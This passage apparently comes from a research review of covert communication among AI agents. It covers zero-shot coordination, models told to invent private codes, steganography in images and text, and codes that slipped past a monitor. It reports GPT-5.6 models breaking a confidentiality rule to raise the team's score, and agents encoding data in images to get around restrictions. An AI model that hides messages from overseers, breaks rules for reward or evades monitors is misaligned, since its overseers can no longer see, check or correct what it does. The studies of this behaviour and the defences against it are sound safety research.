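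The designer must also know the game's symmetries in advance. They are obvious in Hanabi, but *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding all of a game's symmetries is computationally intractable in general. Its method trains several pairs of agents separately and searches only for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's. It then trains new pairs with Other-Play on those relabellings, and repeats the process until agents do as well with unfamiliar partners as with the ones they trained with.

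Bullard and colleagues tested this on a referential game in which some messages cost more than others and some meanings came up more often. These differences can single out one code. Suppose the prize is behind the four doors 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the four symbols cost 0, 1, 2 and 3 units. The perfect code with the lowest average cost, 1 unit, gives lower-cost symbols to likelier doors. The reverse order costs 2 units on average. An overseer who knows the costs and probabilities can work out the best code without seeing any messages. The costs here help determine which code forms, whereas in Skyrms's example a cost failed to dislodge a code that had already formed.

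Even with the right symmetries, Other-Play may leave more than one best strategy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that separately trained agents can then choose incompatible ones. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that it solves the problem as they had defined it. But research on cooperating strangers was trying to avoid arbitrary rules agreed in advance. An overseer has less reason to object to a published rule because, like an open convention in bridge, it can be known to everyone.

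### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, avoids the need to list symmetries. It distinguishes what a hint establishes under the rules from what players read into it. If a partner says a card is green, the card is green, because the rules forbid false hints. If the players also have a convention of mentioning a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play this".

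An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets every past move as if a fixed starting strategy had chosen it, and assumes that future moves will come from the strategy it is now learning. If the starting strategy is random, the agent can infer nothing about why its partner made a move, and learns only the facts that the rules guarantee. It can still plan to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on those facts. Hu and colleagues proved that in turn-based games each starting strategy leads to a single learned strategy, so separate training runs with the same starting strategy should produce the same result.

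"Off-Belief Learning" first tests its training method on a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob wins 10 points for guessing correctly and loses 10 for guessing wrongly. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Self-play agents used the light as a code and scored 10 with a partner that shared the code, but −10 with a partner that had learned the opposite one. Agents trained with off-belief learning showed Bob the pet and scored 5 with every partner.

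After this first level of training, researchers can repeat the process with the new strategy as the starting point. At the second level, agents assume that a partner shares useful facts, and each further level adds another step of inference. The Hanabi scores show the cost of having no conventions and the effect of adding them back:

| Training method | With its own partner | With a partner from another run | With a bot that imitates people |
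|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Giving up conventions entirely lowered the score by about 3 points out of 24. The later levels regained those points through conventions that develop the same way in each run and that an overseer could trace step by step.

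Success with unfamiliar partners does not by itself show that people can read the messages. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that similar models can independently develop covert protocols that outsiders struggle to interpret. The last column of the table is a better guide to readability, although the bot only imitates people.

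Off-belief learning is also hard to apply to ordinary language, because no rule guarantees that a sentence is true. With a random starting strategy, the receiver would treat every sentence as noise, just as the off-belief agents made no use of the light. A designer could instead start from a sender that describes things honestly in plain English and picks synonyms at random. The receiver would then interpret each message by its English meaning and learn nothing from the choice of synonym. The designer would need an accurate model of that honest sender, and would have to train the receiver this way before it learned to read anything else into the words.

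## Language models asked to invent a private language

Language models can produce a code on request, so researchers often tell a model to hide its messages from an overseer and measure how well it does. These tests don't show whether a model would hide anything without being asked.

### A code for ten pictures

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had models that handle both pictures and text play a referential game. The sender and receiver saw the same ten pictures in different orders, and only the sender knew which one was the target. A third model, the overseer, saw the pictures and the message and made its own guess. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

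The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. Some of the flags were real, and a language model had made up the rest. The players were OpenAI's GPT-4o and three models with freely available weights: Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick. All four date from 2024 or early 2025.

Carmeli and colleagues changed only the instructions and did not train any models. In the natural condition, the sender described the target freely within a word limit. In the efficient condition, it first invented words for shapes, colours and combinations that appeared in the ten pictures, then used them to describe the target as briefly as possible. In the covert condition, it invented a private language and was told that it would get the highest score if the receiver succeeded and the overseer failed.

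In the efficient and covert conditions, the receiver either got the sender's code or had to invent its own from the same ten pictures. Each result averages 300 rounds with different targets and candidates, so its standard error is at most 3 percentage points. The table shows the covert results when one model filled all three roles.

| Model | Pictures | Receiver given the sender's code | Receiver with its own code | Overseer |
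|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Solid shapes | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | Flags | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2-VL | Photographs | 44% | 42% | 15% |
| Qwen2-VL | Solid shapes | 45% | 38% | 21% |
| Pixtral | Flags | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| Pixtral | Photographs | 72% | 71% | 12% |
| Pixtral | Solid shapes | 47% | 42% | 12% |

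The models built their covert codes from parts. GPT-4o's had an average of about 17 elements, such as a token for each colour, shape and position, with rules for combining them. Its efficient codes had about 11, roughly one for each picture. With a code built from parts, a sender can describe pictures it has not yet named, but an overseer has fewer meanings to work out, as with the compositional codes of small networks.

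None of this was steganography, because messages such as "r2c2 k8c4" or "zor klo sing" are visibly not English.

### What the overseer's score measures

The GPT-4o overseer picked the right flag 53% of the time, which is a poor result for a code meant to be unintelligible. The amount that leaked can be put in bits. Choosing among ten equally likely pictures takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If a reader is right with probability a, its guesses reveal at least

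log₂ 10 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 9

bits about the target. The second term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the third allows for nine remaining candidates when it is wrong. By this formula, the receiver that had the sender's code got at least 3.1 bits per message and the overseer at least 0.8.

Many of the messages give away their meaning because they are shortened English. GPT-4o described one flag as "blu tri rex diag grin rect", and an overseer that has never seen the code can still look for a blue triangle. The codes for solid shapes leaked less, with a lower bound of 0.13 bits per message.

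Carmeli and colleagues also asked 15 people to read GPT-4o's messages about made-up flags. People chose the right flag 85% of the time from English descriptions of up to five words, and 31% of the time from covert messages of the same length. The second figure has a standard error of about 5 points because so few people took part, but it is clearly better than guessing. GPT-4o did better than people with both kinds of message, so a person's failure to read a code doesn't mean a model would fail.

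The comparison between receiver and overseer is uneven because only the receiver knew that a code was in use. The overseer tried to read each message as ordinary language. A better-informed overseer could ask another copy of the sender's model to invent a private language for the same ten pictures, then use that language to read the message. The receiver with its own code did this without any contact with the sender, so such an overseer would also get 71% on GPT-4o's flags. The real receiver's only remaining advantage would be the sender's dictionary.

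Knowing about the code explains only part of the gap. Carmeli and colleagues also paired each sender with receivers and overseers of a different model. Across the 18 combinations of mixed pair and picture type, receivers that knew about the code and invented their own beat the unaware overseers by an average of only 2 percentage points, compared with 30 points when the sender, receiver and overseer were the same model. A receiver gains a lot from inventing its own code only if it invents nearly the same code as the sender.

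An overseer can also score low because the model is a weak reader. Pixtral's overseer was right 12% of the time on coded messages about photographs, low enough to suggest an almost perfectly private code, but Pixtral also scored 12% as a receiver in the natural condition with a five-word limit. Carmeli and colleagues suspect that a technical fault may explain these natural-language scores. Without a working baseline in plain English, Pixtral's results are weak evidence of how hard its code was to read.

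### Short words that outsiders misread

A code can become hard for outsiders to read even when nobody asks for secrecy. With about ten characters per description, GPT-4o pairs that shared an efficient code identified 89% of flags, compared with 79% in ordinary English. A receiver that didn't know about the code scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on solid shapes.

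In one case, a GPT-4o sender had defined "Redcross" as a red background with a white cross, and used it for the Swiss flag. The receiver had the definition and chose correctly, but the overseer, without it, looked for a red cross and chose another flag. Because the word looked ordinary, nothing in the message would have prompted the overseer to ask for an explanation.

New words also appeared in the natural condition when Carmeli and colleagues limited descriptions to one word. Of the words GPT-4o used, 46% were new for flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for solid shapes. They included "blorple" and "ragolay", which mean nothing to an outsider, and "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", which are easy to guess. Pixtral invented words even more often and Maverick less often. Qwen2-VL invented none, but it often ignored the limit, averaging three words per flag.

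It is unclear how spontaneous these words were. The printed instructions for the natural condition end by telling the sender to describe the picture "using your invented language", although nobody had asked it to invent one. That line may be left over from another condition, but a model could reasonably read it as a request for new words. The word limit must have mattered too, because GPT-4o almost stopped inventing words when it was allowed to use two words.

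These codes were all improvised for one set of pictures. When Carmeli and colleagues had senders revise their codes from one turn to the next, the pairs got no better at the game, although some language models have learned a code from feedback in other experiments.

### Why similar models agree without contact

In one covert game, two copies of Qwen2-VL separately invented private languages for the same ten flags. Both used the same words for all eight colours, including "zor" for blue, "fep" for yellow and "kiv" for orange. The receiver read the sender's message correctly on the first attempt, but the overseer, a third copy, interpreted "qua" as a quarter when it meant a rectangle.

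The two copies had little chance to differ because Carmeli and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so the same input should produce almost the same output. In this game both copies also listed the flags in the same order, which suggests that their inputs were nearly identical. This kind of agreement comes from running the same calculation twice, and it should weaken if the models choose words with some randomness or if each has private information that changes what it writes.

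In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to how people can coordinate without communicating by choosing focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. Two strangers who will win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often both say 1, 50 or 100. A code can begin the same way. For example, if both players find the same new name for "blue" obvious, they share a word without having agreed on it.

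Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions from earlier experiments on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question has several possible answers and no right one. The players either just picked an answer, guessed what somebody else would pick, or tried to match a partner. The measure was the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

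coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose answer j. If six of ten players choose one answer, three choose another and one chooses a third, the index is (30 + 6 + 0) / 90, or 0.4.

When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their lead shrank when the task was to match a partner, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer often depends on culture. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families, because their answers varied less.

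Aharon and colleagues could set how much two of the models reasoned before answering, but more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a shuffled list. Together with the strong results for merely picking, this suggests that the models agreed mostly because they were alike, and less because each worked out what its partner would do.

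These tests measured whether models made matching choices, so they don't show that models can share a whole code, though they suggest when agreement will fail. A rule such as "take the first option" works only if both players see the options in the same order, and an overseer can shuffle the order separately for each player. An overseer can also assign the sender and receiver to different model families. Both steps target agreement that depends on the players being similar, and neither would stop a pair that can discuss its code.

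### Messages hidden in drawings

Models from different companies can sometimes read each other's hidden messages too. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, 50 short messages and asked it to hide each one in a separate ordinary-looking picture, without telling it how. Fable draws by writing a file that lists every shape with its size, position and colour, so it controls each detail exactly.

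Fable repeatedly made similar choices. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it drew a row of similar objects and used the height of each one to stand for a letter. In 23 of these, the objects were buildings in a night skyline. In another picture, 40 stars over a mountain lake spell out a sentence about the monster group in mathematics. Other methods used the tilt or colour of objects.

A new Fable session with no memory of the first then received only a screenshot and recovered 39 of the 50 messages. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, recovered 44, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. The five-message difference could easily be chance, but Astra's score shows that a model can read the messages without being a copy of the model that wrote them.

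That seems to conflict with the flag game, in which mixed pairs did badly unless they shared a code. But the newer models are far more capable, and they could run programs to measure the pictures. The payload also made the task easier, because a row of stars decodes to an English sentence only with the right method, so a reader can keep trying methods until the result makes sense. In the flag game, a receiver that reads "zor" as green instead of blue may get no sign of its mistake, because both colours can appear among the ten flags.

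Fable and Astra had no secret key, so an overseer with a similar model could work out anything the intended receiver could. The pictures hid messages only from readers who were not looking for them. The decoding models knew to look for a message, and Dellinger describes a user who had to give both models quite leading prompts before they found the message in the stars. A model that reviews thousands of pictures without such hints may therefore miss messages it could easily decode.

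Whether agents do this without being asked is a separate question. Dellinger mentions an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions.

### Hiding text inside text

Evaluations of text steganography usually give the sender an everyday request, such as a question about travel, along with a private message and a rule for encoding it. The sender has to hide the message in its answer to the request, and the receiver uses the rule to try to recover it. Most evaluations, including those by Zolkowski and colleagues and the 2024 work on secret collusion by Motwani and colleagues, judge success by whether the receiver recovers the message.

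That score combines the sender's ability to hide the message with the receiver's ability to find it, so a failure could come from either. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities by adding a program that is given the private message and checks whether any of several fixed methods can extract it from the text. They collected 7,200 texts, 400 under each of six rules from each of three of the smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

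The senders differed greatly in how often they encoded the message correctly. One rule was an ordinary acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell the message. Gemini placed every letter correctly in 374 of its 400 texts, Claude in 221 and GPT in 210. In a harder version that used only every other sentence, Gemini succeeded in 338 texts, Claude in 262 and GPT in 17. GPT failed mainly because 337 of its texts had too few sentences to hold the message, which can happen even if a sender understands the rule.

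In 168 texts, the program could extract a message that the receiver had missed. An overseer who judged only by the receiver's answers would have counted these texts as having no working channel, although a better receiver could have read the messages.

Another 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini, carried the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified. For example, one rule required the sender to convert its message into binary digits but left open how the digits should appear in the text. Gemini's 400 texts under this rule contained no strings of 0s and 1s, yet Gemini recovered the message from 331 of them. Tailor and colleagues found that the models had often used the lengths or first letters of ordinary words instead.

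Tailor and colleagues discovered some of these patterns only by examining the texts, so they call this part of their work exploratory. Searching for many patterns can produce false matches, but they found none when they ran the same methods on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages. An overseer who searched only for the patterns named in the rules would have missed all 706. If the program finds nothing, the text may still hold a message in a pattern the program doesn't cover.

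The receivers differed even more than the senders. On the same 158 texts that encoded messages in word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. Claude struggled mostly to find the hidden symbols. On a mixed set of 72 texts, it recovered 5 messages with the original instructions and 57 when the instructions explained where to look. So a model that can't read a channel today may need only a short explanation to do so. A partner could give the model that explanation, and an overseer could give it to a monitor.

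An experiment by Tailor and colleagues is relevant to using noise as a defence. They altered 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by a single letter. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only 4. When they replaced the whole message in 49 texts, Gemini returned the new message in 48. The most likely explanation is that Gemini treats a wrong letter as a mistake and restores a plausible word. If so, hidden messages in ordinary English have some built-in error correction, and an overseer would have to damage a large part of a message to stop it. A message without this redundancy, such as a password, would be easier to disrupt.

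A text can pass both the sender's and the receiver's tests and still read so strangely that any overseer would stop it. Tailor and colleagues check that the private message doesn't appear openly in the text, but this requirement is much weaker than Cachin's or Hopper's.

### Word games that allow veiled hints

Some games allow players to give teammates hints that opponents are meant to miss. In Undercover, most players receive the same secret word and the others receive a similar one. The players take turns describing their words and try to work out who holds which. A clear description helps a player's opponents as well as their teammates. *CoMet* (2025) presents a system that helps language models use metaphors in such games to give hints that teammates can understand but that are not obvious to everyone else.

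The system also played Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word without realising it. Win rates rose by 47% for attackers and 30% for defenders compared with baseline methods. These gains show that veiled language can be useful, but they are weak evidence of a hidden channel. The players in Adversarial Taboo are opponents, so they use metaphors to conceal and mislead, and no partner has to decode them. Undercover is closer to a communication game because teammates gain from understanding each other.

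A metaphor also differs from an invented code because teammates don't need a dictionary to understand it. They can work out the hint from what they already know about the world. Opponents who know the same things can work it out too, so the hint stays private only if the teammate has some extra clue, such as the same secret word, which then works like a key.

An overseer can't forbid indirect language in such a game without ending the game. Rewording the messages may not help either. A hint that depends on the image behind a metaphor still works after the wording changes, and a paraphraser that replaced the metaphor with a literal statement would reveal the secret to everyone.

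## Language models that develop a code while playing

Researchers can test whether language models develop a code without being asked by having two of them play a communication game and not supplying a code. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *Despite Instructions*, and also told the sender to keep the secret confidential.

### Choosing among four sentences

The first game is a version of the four-door game. The sender sees a secret number from 0 to 3 and a short public report on a building inspection. It then chooses one of four summaries of the report, such as "The inspection ended without further action." All four mean much the same, so an overseer learns nothing about the number by reading them. The receiver sees the chosen summary and picks a number, and both models learn whether the team scored.

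Neither model is given a code. Their instructions are to maximize the team's score, with no explanation of what earns a point. The receiver never sees the secret, even after a wrong guess. The models' weights stay fixed, so a code can form only through the history of earlier rounds that each model sees before its next move. As with the doors, the models would win every round by using any of 24 one-to-one codes.

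Dineen and colleagues ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings, then tested each pair on new secrets without adding to its history. Six of the nine pairings did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest and most capable OpenAI model in the experiments, reached 95%. Results also depended on which model played which role. Sol could often recover the secret from the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when they swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final test.

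Sol learned more slowly than a simple procedure would. If the sender never changes its code, the receiver can list all 24 possible codes, cross out those that the feedback rules out, and make the guess that most of the remaining codes support. After eight rounds, this procedure is right about 97% of the time. In a separate set of games, Sol pairs were right only 54% of the time by then. The comparison puts Sol at a slight disadvantage, because its partner could change the code during play.

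### Telling a missing code from one not yet understood

As in the tests of hidden text, a low score can be due to either the sender or the receiver. Dineen and colleagues use two measures to separate these cases. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets. The sender chooses message m for secret s with probability q_S(m | s), and the receiver reads m as s with probability q_R(s | m). The pair's compatibility, J, is its expected accuracy on a new secret:

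J = (1/K) Σₛ Σₘ q_S(m | s) × q_R(s | m)

The second measure, V, is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly and always guesses the secret most likely to have produced the message:

V = (1/K) Σₘ maxₛ q_S(m | s)

J cannot be higher than V. In the game with four doors, V is 100% if the sender uses a different symbol for each door. If the receiver has learned two of the symbols and guesses between the other two doors, J is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4, or 75%. If the receiver has learned nothing, J is 25%, although V is still 100%. But if the sender uses a circle for every door, V is 25%, and no receiver can do better than guessing.

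A high V with a low J therefore means that the code exists but the receiver can't read it yet. To look for such codes, Dineen and colleagues built a dictionary of the sentences each sender used for each secret at the end of a game, then used it to decode the sender's messages from round four. The dictionary was right 9.7 percentage points more often than the receiver had been in that round (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.7 points). Most of the difference came from nine games that ended with perfect accuracy, in which the senders had apparently settled on much of the code before the receivers could read it.

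An overseer who knows the secrets could build the same kind of dictionary, though this one relied on messages sent later in the game. V is harder to estimate when senders write freely. If a sender never repeats a sentence, simple counting would give a V of 100% even when the wording is unrelated to the secret, so the overseer would have to group similar sentences before counting.

### Erased histories, withheld feedback and swapped messages

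Dineen and colleagues tested what the code depended on by changing one condition at a time. The table gives the receiver's final accuracy in each comparison.

| Change | Sender and receiver | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the sender's history | Sol and Sol | 94.7% | 38.8% |
| Erase the receiver's history | Sol and Sol | 94.7% | 24.7% |
| Withhold feedback after round 8 | Sol and Sol | 87.5% | 58.1% |
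| Withhold all feedback | Sonnet and Sol | 64.7% | 25.0% |
| Replace feedback with scores drawn from earlier rounds | Sonnet and Sol | 53.3% | 24.0% |

The receiver couldn't read the code without its history, and guessed 0 on 319 of 320 checks. A sender without its history still helped the receiver a little. It used the same sentence for secret 0 on 79 of 80 checks, and for the other secrets it usually picked the summary whose position on the list matched the number. The researchers shuffled the list every round, so the sentences for those secrets were random. If a sender did this every time, V would be (1 + ¼ + ¼ + ¼)/4, or about 44%, so the receiver's 38.8% was close to the best possible.

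The feedback results show that the models needed more than practice to improve. Both groups of Sol pairs continued playing from the same histories at round eight, when they were right 53.8% of the time. The pairs that were no longer told whether they had scored hardly improved, and neither did pairs given false feedback.

The researchers also swapped messages, a kind of test that Lowe and colleagues recommended for small networks. They kept the secret the same but gave the receiver, Sol, a sentence that Sonnet had chosen for a different secret. When the new sentence differed from the original, Sol guessed the new sentence's secret 74% of the time and the true secret only 8% of the time, so the sentence was causing the guess.

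Part of a code can exist before the first round, because similar models often make the same choices, but feedback can override it. Sol receivers expected four weather sentences to stand for the numbers 1 to 4, with a clear sky as 1 and a thunderstorm as 4. When the sender used a conflicting code, they got every answer wrong at first but had corrected the mistake by round eight.

### Incident updates that pass a monitor

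In the second game, the sender writes its own messages. It plays an investigator at a security company, and the receiver works for a customer who has to block one of four network connections. Only the sender is told which connection is malicious, which is picked at random each round. The team scores if the receiver blocks the right one. The sender has to summarize the same public report every round. According to the report, logs are available, a team is investigating and more updates will follow.

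The sender's instructions describe the finding as confidential and forbid disclosing it to the customer. Each update must be one sentence of 12 to 20 words, with no digits or banned words. A monitor, another copy of Sol, then compares the update with the report. It is told to block any message that discloses or encodes confidential information or goes beyond the report. It sees neither the secret nor the earlier rounds. Unlike in the first game, the sender learns which connection the receiver chose.

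Five models each acted as sender in ten games of 60 rounds, always with Sol as receiver. Like Sol, Terra and Luna are OpenAI models in the GPT-5.6 family, and Opus 5 is from Anthropic. The last column shows how many of the final updates passed the checks and reached the receiver.

| Sender | Receiver's final accuracy | Standard deviation across games | Updates delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 98.8% | 2.6 points | 100% |
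| Terra | 96.2% | 6.7 points | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 36.9% | 38.2 points | 80% |
| Luna | 21.9% | 8.5 points | 94.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 9.9 points | 10% |

Naming one of four connections takes 2 bits, and an accuracy of 98.8% means that Sol's updates passed at least 1.9 of them.

The three low scores have different causes. Sonnet scored below chance because only 16 of its 160 final updates were delivered, and undelivered updates count as errors. The receiver read six of those 16 correctly, but the sample is too small to say much about Sonnet's code. Nearly all of Luna's updates arrived, but the receiver did no better with them than with a standard reply that was identical for every finding. Opus's average was low because it passed the finding reliably in only three of its ten games. In one of those three, Opus encoded the finding in the first letters of adjectives, and the receiver could identify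 13 of 16 findings even without its history.

Dineen and colleagues suggest that Sol and Terra may have crossed a capability threshold that Luna has not. Luna's score may instead reflect obedience to the confidentiality instruction, since a perfectly obedient sender would also leave the receiver to guess. Obedience is a less convincing explanation for Sonnet, because its choice of sentence often gave the secret away in the first game, despite a similar instruction.

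Sol's updates look like ordinary office prose. In the first Sol game, every update about one connection contained the phrase "the investigation team remains assigned", and every update about another contained "the assigned team continues investigating". Both statements fit the report. The receiver identified the finding in all 16 final checks of that game, but in only six when the researchers removed its history.

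The controls gave similar results across all ten Sol games. The receiver was right 26% of the time without its history and 28% of the time with the standard reply. When the researchers substituted an update that Sol had written about a different connection, the receiver chose that connection in all 160 tests.

The monitor made mistakes. Dineen and colleagues reviewed the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra, all of which it had approved. Four contained words whose initials spelled the connection's name, and 42 included a claim that was not in the report, that somebody was already reviewing or investigating the logs. Others contained vaguer additions. A stricter monitor would not have solved the problem, because in the 228 updates with none of these faults, the receiver still identified 220 findings when it had its history, compared with 63 when it did not.

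Limiting the receiver's memory is another possible defence, but the limit would have to be severe. With only the last eight rounds of history, Sol still read 95.6% of its partner's final updates correctly, and with 16 rounds it did as well as with all 60. That test used a finished code, so it doesn't show whether a pair with so little memory could develop one. Rewriting the updates disrupted a finished code, but three pairs still developed a code when a paraphraser rewrote every update from the start.

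### A reward that conflicts with the rule

The sender's instructions are to maximize the team's score "while following all task rules", and one of those rules is not to disclose the finding. But the team can beat 25% only if the receiver learns something about the finding, so a sender that fully respects confidentiality gives up three-quarters of the available points. On a plain reading, the rule limits how the sender may pursue the score, and Sol and Terra broke it.

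The results don't show that Sol or Terra intended to deceive anyone. A model might interpret "disclose" narrowly and think it may let the finding affect its wording. A rule that explicitly forbade this would rule out that interpretation. Or the model might repeat whatever it wrote before earlier successes, much as the urn learners did, without planning a code. The receiver learns the secret either way, so intention matters more for deciding how to train the model than for judging whether the channel is dangerous.

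Earlier versions of the experiment gave more mixed results. When the instructions explicitly allowed the secret to influence the wording, all seven Sol games produced a working channel. In a first study with a confidentiality rule, only two of 20 did. The two studies also used different reports, monitors and feedback for the sender, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Dineen and colleagues then developed the incident game from the confidential study, and all ten Sol games succeeded in it.

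The 98.8% figure therefore comes from a task unusually well suited to developing a code. The report never changes, so any difference in wording stands out to the receiver. There are only four possible secrets, the reward depends entirely on passing them on, and feedback arrives after every message. Agents working on varied tasks with delayed or ambiguous results would find it harder to learn which words mattered. The low success rate in the earlier study suggests that such details can make a large difference.

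### What the players can remember

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) made a similar game easier by asking the players to develop consistent conventions and by showing both players the correct answer after every round. The sender used two or three letters from a tiny alphabet to identify one of eight objects, such as a small red circle, and the receiver chose among four candidates. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, played both roles for 200 rounds.

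All players could see the previous 20 rounds, and some also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote each round. The table shows accuracy in the final 50 rounds. Each figure is an average over eight games when there were eight possible messages, and over three games otherwise.

| Possible messages | With a notebook | Without a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 25 | 86.7% | 74.7% |
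| 64 | 76.0% | 58.0% |

With eight messages for eight objects, the players had none to spare. If the sender used the same letters for two objects early on, the pair rarely repaired the mistake, so games tended to end either fairly well or badly. With 25 messages, the sender could move one of the objects to an unused combination. Giving agents a fixed menu with no more messages than they need might therefore help to block codes, but perhaps only between weaker models, since Sol reached 95% with four sentences for four secrets.

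Notebooks helped because players could record what they had learned. In single games with 64 possible messages, players without a notebook did no better when they could see the last 40 rounds than when they could see the last 20. A pair with notebooks reached 94% while seeing only the last ten. Some senders with notebooks later broke a working code by giving old messages new meanings.

A notebook could also help an overseer. One sender wrote in its notebook that A meant red, B small, C blue, D circle and E square, which is most of the dictionary. The researchers could read this, though the receiver couldn't. An overseer with access to agents' notes may therefore learn a code much faster than one who reads only their messages, at least while the agents write their notes in plain language.

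Talebirad and colleagues also tested a public table, which the overseer could read too, listing which messages had worked for which objects. With 27 possible messages, pairs with this table were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for pairs with notebooks. These results come from one small model, and many conditions were tested in only one game, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

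Dineen and colleagues also cite GlossoGen (2026), a project by Elias Stengel-Eskin and others in which groups of language-model agents developed a language under pressure to communicate.

### Shorthand and shared habits

People who talk repeatedly about the same things usually shorten what they say. A visitor may first need directions to "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", but next time "the patio" is enough. Language models have often failed to do this. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even capable models kept writing detailed descriptions after their partners no longer needed them.

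Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to use shorthand. In simulated games, it described the same four pictures several times to another model. It produced four descriptions each turn, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' accuracy rose by 16%. By the fourth time they saw a picture, people responded 52% faster to its descriptions than to those of a model that did not adapt.

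The people who played could follow this shorthand, so it was not secret, but someone who arrived at the end of the game would have missed the conversation that gave the short names their meaning. The result also depended on rewarding both success and brevity. When training rewarded only success, messages became 7% longer over the game, and when it rewarded only brevity, listeners struggled to understand them. Developers who reward agents for finishing a task with fewer words may therefore encourage shorthand that the agents' overseers find hard to read.

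A convention can also spread through a whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random. Each chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents saw only their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter within about 15 rounds. The least advanced model took longer.

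The agents learned by a simple rule: repeat a choice that succeeded and switch after a failure. In one test with two letters, they repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a successful first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. The letters carried no information about a secret, so the group had agreed only on a label, which is much less than a code. The result still supports the concern that agents who swap partners while they keep learning will converge on a common code.

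Ashery and colleagues also overturned a convention by adding enough agents that always used another letter. The number required depended on the letter and the model. In principle, a designer could add agents that always use plain wording to disrupt a hidden code, though a habit of using one letter may be much easier to overturn than a code that earns a reward.

### Numbers in four classic games

Players who don't share a reward may also want to influence each other. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Before choosing, each agent could send ten numbers of up to three digits. The instructions gave the numbers no meaning. Both agents ran on the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3) and had either a cooperative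 or a selfish personality.

The messages showed clear patterns. In single-round games, the five most common numbers made up 65% to 100% of what the agents sent, and the most common ones came from the payoff table. For example, in the game Snowdrift, both players get 3 if they cooperate, while a player who lets the other do the work gets 5. In 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish agent, the cooperative one sent ten 3s and the selfish one sent ten 5s.

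Buscemi and colleagues tested whether the receivers used the numbers by comparing each agent's choice with the most frequent number in the message it had received. They tested each combination of model, game and personalities separately. In single-round games where the instructions asked the agents to send a message, they found a significant association in 21 of 60 combinations, while chance alone would produce about three. When a computer program supplied random numbers instead, they found no significant association in any of 53 combinations.

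But the association was just as common, in 23 of 57 combinations, when models were asked only for random numbers, with no mention of communication. A model's numbers may therefore influence the reader even when no message is intended. The difference between the two conditions was clearer in repeated games, where associations appeared in 29 of 69 combinations for messages and 12 of 63 for supposedly random numbers.

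None of this shows a dependable code. In 18 games of Stag Hunt, in which cooperating benefits a player only if the other player also cooperates, the cooperative agent sent ten 4s and received ten 3s. It then cooperated in nine of those games and defected in the other nine. Across models, messages did not consistently raise or lower cooperation. In the first version of the study, which covered only GPT-4o, Buscemi and colleagues called these exchanges covert communication. The later version describes them as "instructed, not spontaneous".

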